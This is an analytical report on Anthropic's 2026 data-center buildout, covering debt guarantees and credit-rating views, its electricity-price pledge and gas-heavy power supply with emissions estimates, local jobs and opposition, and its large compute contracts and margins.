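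Curcuruto lowered the bank's recommendation on Broadcom's bonds from overweight to market weight. The bank also tested a case in which nobody would buy the chips and Broadcom had to take all of the platform's debt onto its books. Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom* reports that in that case Broadcom's net leverage, its debt minus its cash as a multiple of yearly earnings, would rise from about 0.9 to about 3 by the end of 2028. The bank thought Broadcom could survive this, but wanted it to control the growth of its guarantees.

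Rating agencies have reached similar views. S&P called the June backstop a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, and Huxiu reported that S&P was leaning towards counting the guarantees as debt. According to KSL, Moody's ranked Broadcom among the strongest of the big technology companies but saw more danger if the company did several such deals in a short time.

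KBRA prefers to analyze fixed obligations and conditional support separately when it assesses large technology companies. That makes sense in normal times, since a guarantee costs Broadcom nothing while Anthropic pays. S&P's approach is safer in a slump, because Broadcom would have to pay while losing chip orders from Anthropic and perhaps from others.

S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB in July, after counting $260 billion of future leases as debt. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB as AI buildout widens cash deficit* reports that Oracle depended on OpenAI for about half of its $638 billion in contracted future revenue. BBB is still investment grade, but a guarantor that came under the same pressure would be less useful to lenders.

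Google has more room to take on debt than Broadcom or Oracle, as its parent, Alphabet, is rated AA+. But S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that Alphabet and five other large technology companies will spend more cash than their businesses generate in both 2026 and 2027. The companies that lenders want as guarantors will therefore be borrowing heavily for their own data centers.

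The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. It listed SPVs that rely on leases, backstops and guarantees among the causes of opacity, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It estimated that the largest cloud companies had over $4 trillion in debts and commitments outside their balance sheets, and warned that these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

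The Anthropic deals are only partly circular. In the simplest form of circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money to spend on the supplier's products. Here outside lenders provide the cash, and the B lenders and Blackstone would lose money if the chips and Anthropic's payments fell short. Anthropic also has paying customers. But a few companies have several roles in the deals. Google is a supplier, shareholder and guarantor, while Apollo owns the SPV through Atlas SP and lends to it through Athene. A fall in Anthropic's revenue could therefore hurt a chip company, a bitcoin miner and an insurer's retirement business at about the same time.

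The financing is better described as opaque. Broadcom's quarterly report gives the $29 billion limit but refers to Anthropic only as "a customer", although Broadcom had named it when announcing the deal. Cape Fear Advisors had to combine documents from several companies to describe the SPV, and found that each company had followed the disclosure rules. The firm's *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that mentioned Anthropic, none of which Anthropic had written.

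The Bank of England also said that borrowing for AI may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would affect AI companies even if every lease were paid on time. Each additional percentage point of interest on October's $63 billion would add up to $630 million a year, and Anthropic would probably have to cover such an increase in its lease payments on any future deal. Higher rates can make some data centers no longer worth building, even if lenders are still willing to finance them.

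## Electricity, jobs and local opposition in 2026

When Anthropic announced its $50 billion investment, it didn't say where the electricity would come from. The five sites later linked to the investment will need roughly 1.7 to 2.1 GW at full power, including cooling. In February 2026, Anthropic made a public promise about its data centers' effect on other people's electricity bills. It said less about the power plants that would supply them, and outside researchers expect most of the electricity to come from natural gas.

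### The promise about electricity bills

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover any increase in electricity prices that consumers face because of its data centers. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, described this as covering the full cost of the electricity the data centers use. That undersells it, since every customer pays for its own electricity. Anthropic was offering to pay costs that would normally end up on other customers' bills. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* contains four commitments on power:

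| Subject | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | To pay 100% of the necessary upgrades through higher monthly charges | Who pays the rest if it leaves early |
| New power plants | To work to bring new generation online to match its needs | The deadline and the type of plant |
| Price effects in the meantime | To estimate them with utilities and outside experts, and cover them | The formula, and how consumers would get the money |
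| Peak demand | To invest in systems that cut its power use when demand is highest | How much it would cut, and how often |

The promise applies to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own workloads, which should include the five sites even though Anthropic leases them. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from companies such as Amazon and Google, so a large part of its electricity use may fall outside the firm commitments. Macquarie (2026) said in August that the promise would also apply to the new data centers that Macquarie and GIC will own and lease to Anthropic.

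Anthropic gave no details of any agreements with energy companies on the day it made the promise, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity infrastructure costs to protect consumers*. No payment to consumers or contract with a utility under the promise appears to have become public since then. Payments for price effects would be early at the five sites, where only 42 MW had a confirmed opening by early November. But Anthropic or its landlords should already have some contracts for grid upgrades, because a utility usually settles who will pay for a connection before building it. Publishing those contracts would be a simple way to show that the promise has had an effect.

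Microsoft had made a similar promise in January, and OpenAI made one around the same time as Anthropic. The White House followed in March with a Ratepayer Protection Pledge for leading technology companies, and in July it added nearly 200 utilities, data center developers and governors. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026) reported that President Trump had described the pledge as "PR help" and that it was unclear whether consumers would save anything. *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* (Worland, 2026) pointed out that the pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Anthropic's promise is also voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, unless a utility writes it into a contract.

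### How a data center changes other customers' bills

A utility may have to build transmission lines and substations to connect a large user, and it normally recovers the cost from all its customers over many years. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reports that customers in seven states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024. The seven are among the 13 eastern and midwestern states where PJM, a grid operator, runs all or part of the grid.

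New demand can also raise the price of the power itself. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it generally pays every plant in an area the same price per megawatt. In July 2026 it bought about 138,000 MW for 2028/29, 6,831 MW less than it needed for reliability, according to PJM figures reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026).

Suppose a 300 MW data center raises the auction price by $10 per megawatt per day, a figure chosen only for illustration. Customers across the region would then pay about $500 million more a year, including only about $1.1 million from the data center itself. A company that promised to cover the effect on everyone else would owe nearly all of the $500 million. The missing formula matters so much because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center, and two competent experts could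 reach very different estimates. Texas has no such auction, so the calculation there would have to use the hourly price of electricity.

A large customer can also lower bills, because many of a utility's costs stay the same however much electricity it sells. Imagine a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 10 cents for those costs. A data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 230 MW:

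| Extra fixed cost of serving the data center | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour sold |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the grid had room to spare | 8.3 cents |
| $200 million a year | 10 cents |
| $300 million a year | 10.8 cents |

Lake Mariner may be closer to the top row than most sites because it can use the heavy transmission lines of a closed coal plant. But the plant no longer generates electricity, so the data center has to get it from somewhere else.

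Other customers benefit only as long as the data center stays. Anthropic plans to pay for grid upgrades through its monthly charges, and a transmission line can last much longer than a ten-year lease. If Anthropic left before it had paid for the line, the utility would have to recover the rest of the cost from someone else, unless the contract included an exit payment. Some proposed data centers are never built. Chris Crosby, who runs the developer Compass Data Centers, told Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator with a podcast on data centers, that land speculators were holding places in the queue for grid connections but couldn't build anything themselves. He said regulators were considering policy changes because of demand that might never materialize.

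Data centers can help the grid cheaply by cutting their power use at peak times, since a grid needs enough plants and lines for its busiest hours. Idle chips cost about $17 million a day per gigawatt, so a 1 GW data center that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would waste about $35 million, or about 0.6% of the chips' annual cost. Anthropic would also lose revenue, perhaps several times the $35 million, but it could schedule training jobs around peak hours more easily than customers' requests.

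American electricity prices rose 7.1% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and the Kleinman Center says several reports point to data centers as the main cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* reports that prices in data center regions had risen 12–16% faster than the national average. Fuel prices and repairs to old grids also vary by region, so data centers may not account for the whole difference. The consulting firm ICF, cited by Boak, expects growing electricity demand to raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. The width of that range suggests how hard it would be to calculate one company's share.

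### An estimate of 87% gas and 11% coal

Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), published on 16 November, tries to work out where Anthropic's electricity will come from in 2028. The researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They collected Anthropic's known contracts from company filings, partners' announcements and press reports.
2. Of the 15 GW that Anthropic had contracted by October, they matched between 5.9 and 9.6 GW to particular sites in the United States.
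3. For each site they identified the plants likely to supply the extra electricity. These could be gas turbines on the site, new gas plants on the grid, or existing plants that would run more.
4. They combined those plants' emissions with an estimate of how much power Anthropic would use on average.

They concluded that about 87% of the electricity would come from gas and 11% from coal. Emissions would be between 17 and 38 million tonnes of CO2 a year, with a middle estimate of 32 million. That is slightly more than all of California's power plants emitted in 2024, and about 2% of US power sector emissions.

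The study covers every American site the researchers could match to an Anthropic contract, including capacity from companies such as Amazon and SpaceX. The five sites behind the $50 billion pledge would account for only about a fifth of the 9.6 GW.

The middle estimate of 32 million tonnes looks high. The project puts Anthropic's emissions at 469 to 488 kilograms of CO2 per megawatt-hour. To emit 32 million tonnes at that rate, the data centers would have to draw about 7.6 GW on average, or around 80% of the full 9.6 GW. That is the top of Epoch AI's typical range for data centers, 60–80%. At 60%, emissions would be about 24 million tonnes. The estimate also assumes that the capacity will be running in 2028, but parts of Lake Mariner and Barber Lake are already late.

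### Why the accounting method matters

The very high fossil share comes mostly from an assumption about which plants respond to new demand. Wind and solar farms produce whatever the weather allows, and nuclear reactors usually run close to full power already, so none of them can produce much more when a data center switches on. Gas and coal plants can, so the project assigns them nearly all of Anthropic's added demand for grid electricity. It would count new wind or solar farms if Anthropic paid for them, but it found that the company had made no such commitment in the United States. Anthropic's only public commitments to renewable power were in Norway and Canada.

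This method, called marginal accounting, is the right one for estimating the emissions Anthropic adds. The common alternative assigns every customer on a grid the same average mix of power, including existing nuclear, wind and solar. Gas plants at the data centers would still supply about a quarter of Anthropic's electricity. If those plants emit 500 kilograms per megawatt-hour and the rest of the electricity is counted at the American average of 348 kilograms, the middle estimate under the alternative falls from 32 million tonnes to about 26 million.

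*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) found that 403 large data centers operating between May 2024 and April 2025 got almost 60% of their electricity from fossil fuels. If the grid electricity had the same mix, the fossil share would fall further, from 98% to around 70%.

A smaller fossil share doesn't guarantee lower emissions, however. Guidi and colleagues estimated that those data centers' electricity produced about 560 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, 52% more than the national average. That is also more than the estimate for Anthropic, even though its power would be almost entirely fossil. Coal emits about twice as much CO2 as gas for the same electricity, so a grid that mixes coal with nuclear power can emit more than one that runs on gas. According to the project, Anthropic's data centers are in areas that depend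 heavily on coal and gas. Using the average mix of those grids might therefore lower the total by less than using the national average would, or even raise it.

The marginal method is most convincing for the next few years. Over a longer period, higher demand raises prices and encourages developers to build new plants, including solar and wind farms that no AI company has ordered. The project limits its claim to the short term, but it also counts about 200 GW of new fossil plants planned for the grid, largely because of data centers. If developers build most of those, the electricity that meets the added demand may not be much cleaner in the longer term.

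The project says Anthropic's emissions could exceed the combined 2025 total for Google, Microsoft and Meta, which is about 33 million tonnes from purchased electricity. This comparison is unfair to Anthropic because its emissions are calculated using marginal plants, while the other three companies' figures use average grid mixes. Even with marginal plants, only the upper part of Anthropic's range exceeds 33 million tonnes.

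### Anthropic's case for gas

Anthropic says on its data center development page that much of its new power is natural gas, because gas is available quickly and can follow demand, according to KIberblick's *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas* (2026). The company also says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power and plans renewable projects in regions with good conditions. It contributes to Frontier, which pays for removing CO2 from the atmosphere.

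Speed is a serious argument for gas, because chips lose a lot of money while they wait for power. KIberblick accepts that American grid connections can take years, but argues that a company of Anthropic's size could sign long contracts for wind and solar farms that wouldn't be built otherwise. Other large companies have done this for years. KIberblick wants AI companies to help finance at least one new kilowatt-hour of renewable power for every additional kilowatt-hour they take from gas. This wouldn't power a data center on a still night, but it would reduce the grid's total emissions.

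An Anthropic policy report had recommended that the government speed up permits for geothermal, natural gas and nuclear plants. Of the three, gas can usually deliver a large amount of new power soonest.

The promise about electricity prices may also push Anthropic towards gas. It commits the company to new generation that matches its needs, and on-site gas plants provide that without making households pay for new transmission lines. But buying a lot more gas can raise both heating and electricity bills, because many households heat with gas and power plants burn it. Anthropic's IPO filing warns that competition for power could drive up gas prices, according to KIberblick. Because the promise mentions only electricity prices, it could in principle cover the effect of expensive gas on electricity bills, but not on heating bills.

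### $3.4 billion for gas generators

In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators (relayed in Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators for its data centres, FT reports*). OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but in late September it took over the orders and the installation work. The Financial Times called the deal the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company.

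The report relied on one person who knew about the deal, and both companies declined to comment. It has some independent support. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) found that OnePWR's financial adviser, Piper Sandler, lists a $3.4 billion sale of the company's power-generation platform to an unnamed AI lab. The amount matches the report's, but Piper Sandler doesn't give the capacity.

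The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, while the data centers they could supply cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of critical IT load. After cooling and power losses, the generators' 1.7 GW would run about 1.2 GW of computers. Using those computers five and a half months sooner would be worth as much to Anthropic as the generators cost. Taking over a two-year-old order probably saved at least some waiting.

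The purchase also leaves Anthropic with new risks. Anthropic said in its amended filing of 2 November that it pays the fuel costs at some planned data centers with on-site gas plants, and that these sites may face pipeline bottlenecks. The filing doesn't connect those terms to the OnePWR deal. As a rough guide, if all 1.7 GW ran at 75% of capacity, each $1 rise in the price of gas per million British thermal units would cost Anthropic about $100 million a year.

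Anthropic will also have to hire people to keep the machines running or pay a contractor to do it, because OnePWR's staff didn't move to Anthropic. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes data center developers who lack the expertise to operate their turbines and call power companies for help with broken ones.

The generators' destination is unknown. They may not supply any of the five sites, and the Better Data Center Project may not have counted them among the 2.5 GW of on-site gas power in its study. The project found that 80% of that 2.5 GW comes from engines and simple turbines, which release their exhaust heat. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to run a second turbine, so it burns less gas for the same electricity.

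Environmental groups reacted quickly to the purchase. Climate Power, a campaign group, said in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) that Anthropic now had a larger air pollution footprint than xAI/SpaceX, whose gas-powered complex near Memphis had become notorious. The comparison is less clear-cut than the headline suggests, because Anthropic also rents computing power at the Memphis complex.

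Worland (2026) noted in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that Anthropic was relying on gas for its coming data centers while saying little about the climate. The company said more about whether it could get enough power. In its IPO filing, it warned that delays in securing energy and water could slow the addition of new computing capacity (Heatmap News, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash*, 2026).

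### What 800 permanent jobs amount to

Anthropic promised 800 permanent jobs, so its $50 billion investment comes to $62.5 million per job, which is very high even for heavy industry. But about two thirds of the money goes on computers made elsewhere, so the total is a poor measure of how much is being built locally. Land, buildings and utility works for the five sites would cost about $17 billion at Epoch AI's usual rate, or $21 million per permanent job.

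The number is plausible. It equals 160 jobs per site, or a little over one for every two megawatts. Crosby said that one Compass campus has 600 full-time jobs, counting those at Compass and its customer. He also claimed that each campus job supports four outside it, such as jobs maintaining air conditioners and generators. He has an interest in a high number, and some of those workers would presumably have had other jobs anyway. If his ratio held for Anthropic's sites, they would support another 3,200 jobs.

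No public count of the people hired so far appears to exist. At the promised ratio, the first 42 MW at Lake Mariner would employ about two dozen people permanently, perhaps more because even a small data center needs staff around the clock. Anthropic's wording became vaguer within three months, and in February it spoke of "hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of construction jobs" from its current projects. The construction jobs are temporary, and about half of them would probably have existed anyway.

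The value of the jobs to a town or state depends partly on how much tax it gives up to get them. Texas, for example, exempts large data centers that meet certain conditions from its 6.25% state sales tax on equipment. The computers for Barber Lake and Abernathy would cost nearly $10 billion at Epoch AI's usual rate. If both sites qualified for a full exemption, the state would give up about $610 million on the first set of chips. The two sites' share of the promised jobs is about 210, so the exemption would cost $2.9 million per permanent job. That is about 20 years of the average salary that Fluidstack announced, and the owners will want to replace the chips long before then.

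Supporters of such exemptions argue that a data center would otherwise go to another state and pay nothing. That is reasonable when a developer has several sites to choose from, but weaker when suitable sites are scarce. Fluidstack, for example, went to West Texas largely because bitcoin miners had land and power connections there.

A small workforce can even be an advantage. Crosby said communities used to like data centers because they brought in a lot of value and put little strain on the roads. A town that collects property tax on billions of dollars' worth of buildings may do well with 160 workers, unless it has waived most of that tax.

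### Public opinion and local disputes

In a Gallup survey conducted from 2 to 18 March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their local area. Some of them may accept data centers elsewhere, since people often oppose large projects only when they are near their homes. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who considered data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in a survey that ended on 9 August. Both results appear on AIAIAI.FYI.

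Politicians of both parties took up the issue before the midterm elections in November. New York matters most for Anthropic's pledge, because Lake Mariner is there. In early February, state senators introduced a bill that would temporarily halt all new permits for data centers and create a commission to study their effect on electricity and gas rates. Anthropic made its promise on electricity prices about a week later, and SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that the company had probably felt pressured into it. Crews were already working on Fluidstack's buildings at Lake Mariner, so a halt to new permits would mainly threaten later expansion. In Washington, Senator Chris Van Hollen and other Democrats had proposed making AI companies pay for any increase in electricity prices, which would turn promises like Anthropic's into a legal duty.

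Opposition rarely seems to stop the very largest projects. AIAIAI.FYI's map shows 96 large AI data centers running or under construction, and eight projects that residents or courts have contested or blocked, or that the developer has cancelled. The eight cases probably understate the resistance, because the site compiles them by hand and a developer who meets strong opposition early may leave before there is a project to map.

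Anthropic is indirectly involved in one of the bigger disputes, a lawsuit against xAI over the gas turbines at its Memphis site, where Anthropic is a customer. Anthropic's promise on electricity prices would do little for people who are complaining about air quality. In its IPO filing, Anthropic acknowledges that it may face more scrutiny from investors and the communities where it operates.

A town that has lost its main industry won't necessarily welcome a data center. Clements described Hayden, Colorado, which is looking for something to replace its closing coal plant but still doesn't want data centers. Barker, which also lost a coal plant, already had a bitcoin mine when the data center came.

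Clements said that by the time a data center comes up at a local meeting, others have often already decided on its location, power supply and tax breaks. Crosby agreed that every local concern deserves an answer, and partly blamed officials who had allowed data centers too close to homes. Residents can also find it hard to know whom to ask when several companies are involved. Crews were already at work in Barker when Anthropic announced its plans, but the company named only the state.

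## Why Anthropic signed far more capacity in 2026

Three weeks after Anthropic announced its $50 billion investment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about the danger of buying too much compute. He suggested at a New York Times event that some AI companies were taking on too much risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). By October 2026, Anthropic had contracted for about 15 GW, roughly ten times the capacity of the five sites in the original project.

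### Amodei's argument about how much to buy

Data centers take one to two years to build, so an AI company has to predict its revenue that far ahead. It may go bankrupt if it buys too much compute, but it loses customers to competitors if it buys too little. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reported that Amodei wanted to be "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning that Anthropic should be able to pay its bills even if revenue turned out worse than in nine out of ten plausible futures. High profit margins leave more room for error in these predictions.

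On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei used Anthropic's revenue to illustrate the risk of buying too much compute. Annualized revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy even if revenue reached $800 billion. The shortfall could be much larger. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the compute bill. If the second tenfold increase came a year late, it would be $100 billion.

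His host, Dwarkesh Patel, thought this conflicted with Amodei's other predictions. Amodei expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two, and Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. Amodei replied that revenue could come late even if the technology arrived on time, because customers take time to adopt it and drugs have to go through trials. He thought Anthropic had bought enough compute to grow very strongly, but not to grow tenfold again in a year.

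Amodei said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, but its spending was still comparable to that of the biggest.

### Demand outran the plan

Revenue then grew faster than the tenfold annual rate he hadn't bought capacity for. At that rate, run-rate revenue would have risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $17 billion in early April, $23 billion at the end of May and $35 billion at the end of July. Anthropic passed $30 billion by early April. Run-rate revenue was $47 billion when the company submitted its draft IPO filing at the start of June, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Parekh, citing Axios, reports over $65 billion for the end of July.

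In May, Amodei attributed Anthropic's "difficulties with compute" to 80-fold growth, Fortune (2026) reported. That figure must be an annualized rate, because revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth.

Customers noticed the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying users facing usage limits and outages, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that frequent downtime was pushing some business clients to competitors. Anthropic admitted in April that growth had affected reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. The best evidence that computing power was the bottleneck came in May, when Anthropic rented a data center from Elon Musk's SpaceX and, the same day, doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying subscribers. It also stopped lowering those limits at peak times for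 two of its plans.

Buying too little capacity also raised Anthropic's costs, because the company covers the shortfall with short-term compute, which is more expensive than capacity reserved years ahead. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the company's amended IPO filing put the cost of short-term compute at $5.0 billion for a single quarter. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion.

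Anthropic didn't necessarily abandon Amodei's rule when it started signing larger contracts, because its revenue had grown. A commitment of $10 billion a year would have exceeded its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025, but would have been about a fifth of it in May 2026. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, described an April agreement with Google and Broadcom as both Anthropic's largest compute commitment so far and part of a "disciplined approach", and the two descriptions are compatible. But *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past.

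### The main contracts

| Date in 2026 | Supplier | Capacity | Length | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Google and Broadcom | 5 GW, starting in 2027 | To 2031 for Broadcom's part | – | TPUs, partly through Google's cloud |
| April | Amazon | Up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | Ten years | More than $100 billion | Cloud capacity, mainly Trainium chips |
| May to October | SpaceX | More than 300 MW in the first deal | To 2029, with 90 days' notice | Up to $120.5 billion | Rented Nvidia GPUs |
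| 6 July | TeraWulf, in Hawesville, Kentucky | 401 MW | 20 years | About $19 billion | Lease of a data center |
| August | Riot Platforms | – | – | $9 billion | Computing deal |
| 10 August | Theseus Infrastructure | – | Long-term | – | Leases of several data centers |

The Amazon terms and the 5 GW figure for Google and Broadcom come from Anthropic's own announcements. Google provides part of that 5 GW as cloud services, and Broadcom supplies the rest as TPUs (Google Cloud, 2026). Broadcom's share is about 3.5 GW, according to a securities filing reported by Verdict, which presumably leaves about 1.5 GW for Google's cloud.

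The dollar figures in the table are hard to compare because they cover different things. Amodei estimated that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Over ten years at that price, 5 GW from Amazon would cost $500 billion to $750 billion, while $100 billion would pay for an average of 0.7 to 1 GW. Trainium chips may be cheaper than average, but not five times cheaper, so the 5 GW is most likely a ceiling and the firm commitment much smaller. Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic on signing and may add up to $20 billion, so some of the money Anthropic has to spend came from Amazon.

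TeraWulf's $19 billion comes to about $2.4 million per megawatt a year. This is a quarter more than Fluidstack agreed to pay the same company at Lake Mariner in 2025, and it doesn't include chips. Part of the increase may only reflect the longer lease, as at Barber Lake. The 401 MW site is a former aluminum smelter that already has transmission lines and fiber-optic connections. Even so, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the first capacity would come in the second half of 2027 and the rest in 2028.

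Anthropic had to rely on Amazon and SpaceX to relieve its capacity shortage in 2026. The first SpaceX agreement covered all of Colossus 1, a gas-powered data center in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have the capacity within the month. SpaceX could provide it that quickly because the chips were already running.

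InterCapital, citing SpaceX's IPO filing, puts the price of access to Colossus 1 and its successor at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic has since added more capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of the two agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Either company can give notice to end the first agreement from January 2027 and the second from March. Anthropic could therefore lose its fastest-arriving capacity sooner than the rest, and SpaceX is a rival with its own AI models. The right to leave also suits Anthropic, which isn't sure how long its shortage will last.

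Anthropic was also turning to smaller suppliers. Besides the bitcoin miner Riot, Parekh lists the neocloud Nscale and another miner, IREN. IREN's multiyear deal was still unannounced in mid-October. Anthropic was in talks with Stream Data Centers for up to a gigawatt of capacity. Stream had just bought two sites from a failed hydrogen project. Such companies held grid connections that the big cloud companies had missed or turned down, much as Fluidstack's landlords did in 2025.

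### Anthropic Direct

In its IPO filing, Anthropic calls the approach it began with Fluidstack "Anthropic Direct." Anthropic leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that partners find the land, power and facilities and then manage the data centers. Anthropic expects this approach to make up a growing share of its compute investment.

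At the five original sites, Fluidstack stands between Anthropic and most of the landlords. The deals of summer 2026 shortened the chain:

| | The five Fluidstack sites | Hawesville | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | A project company at each site | TeraWulf | Macquarie's funds and GIC |
| Tenant | Fluidstack, which leases the capacity on to Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
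| Operator | Fluidstack | TeraWulf | Theseus |

TeraWulf expects to own, develop and operate the Hawesville campus, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. Operating the campus does not necessarily include running the chips.

The asset manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, set up Theseus Infrastructure to develop data centers only for Anthropic, each adapted to Anthropic's needs. Dina stressed that Macquarie's funds and GIC own Theseus together and will supply most of the equity for each project. The three companies did not disclose capacity, sites, a timetable or an amount of money. In August, outsiders could not tell whether Theseus would become larger than the Fluidstack project or remain a framework with a few buildings.

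At one point Anthropic seems to have wanted to do even more itself. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* cites a June report by The Information that Anthropic had signed over a dozen preliminary agreements to lease and operate American data centers, and had discussed financial support from Google. In the filing four months later, partners operate the data centers. Anthropic may have decided that it had no advantage in running cooling plants, or it may still plan to run them at a few sites.

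Others pay for construction, as at the Fluidstack sites. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

The approach also eases Amodei's problem of guessing demand years ahead. Anthropic described its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Buildings take the longest to get but account for about a third of the capital cost. At Hawesville's rent, a gigawatt of empty buildings would cost $2.4 billion a year, compared with Amodei's figure of $10 billion to $15 billion for a gigawatt with chips. If demand disappoints before Anthropic has ordered the chips, it would lose much less money. But it usually has to order computing power 12 to 18 months before it can use it, which limits how long it can wait.

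Global Data Center Hub adds that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished, but this is true only up to a point. The expensive design changes at Barber Lake suggest that a landlord can't easily provide a building that fits any chip. New generations of chips may also need more power per rack or different cooling.

Anthropic's other reason is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it as well as supplying it with compute. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage and could learn about its business from how much compute it buys. A landlord like TeraWulf has no AI model of its own to favor. Leasing directly also removes the cloud company's profit margin, which is presumably what Anthropic means by "long-term economic advantages".

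Anthropic's independence from the cloud companies still leaves it reliant on Google, though, which provides chips and rent guarantees at the first of these sites. Its software may protect it better, because it assigns work to four families of chips: Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. The company says this took years of investment. Anthropic can move some of its work if one supplier raises prices or runs short.

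### Testing the 85% margin in Louisiana

Anthropic has been pressing its partners to build faster. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* gave the reason that every server it plugs in sooner "could be wildly profitable". The example was River Bend, the 245 MW site in Louisiana, with estimated revenue of $1.3 billion a month. Christian Okoye of the research firm Occam Edge estimated that leasing the chips from a cloud provider would cost about $200 million a month. That leaves about $1.1 billion, a margin of 85%.

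The cost looks about right, even though Anthropic won't use a cloud provider there. Its chip leases, estimated earlier at $8.2 billion a year for all the racks in the June deal, would cost about $120 million to $170 million a month for 245 MW, depending on how many megawatts those racks use. Renting a building at TeraWulf's rates would add $40 million to $50 million a month, and electricity about $14 million. The total would be $170 million to $230 million a month before Fluidstack's fee, for a margin of 82–87%.

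Revenue is much harder to estimate. The $1.3 billion a month is equivalent to $64 billion a year per gigawatt. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's total revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is $67 billion at an annual rate. Parekh cites a projection by the newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic's capacity would rise from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026. If those are year-end figures and growth was steady, Anthropic had about 3.65 GW in the middle of the quarter, so the company as a whole earned about $18 billion a year per gigawatt, less than a third of the Louisiana figure.

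Most of the gap comes from training, which brings in no revenue directly. The Louisiana estimate leaves training out, so the fair comparison is with the part of Anthropic's capacity that serves customers:

| Share of Anthropic's compute used for inference | Yearly revenue per GW of inference | Monthly revenue from 245 MW of inference | Margin after $200 million in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $55 billion | $1.13 billion | 82% |
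| Half | $37 billion | $0.75 billion | 73% |
| Two thirds | $28 billion | $0.56 billion | 65% |

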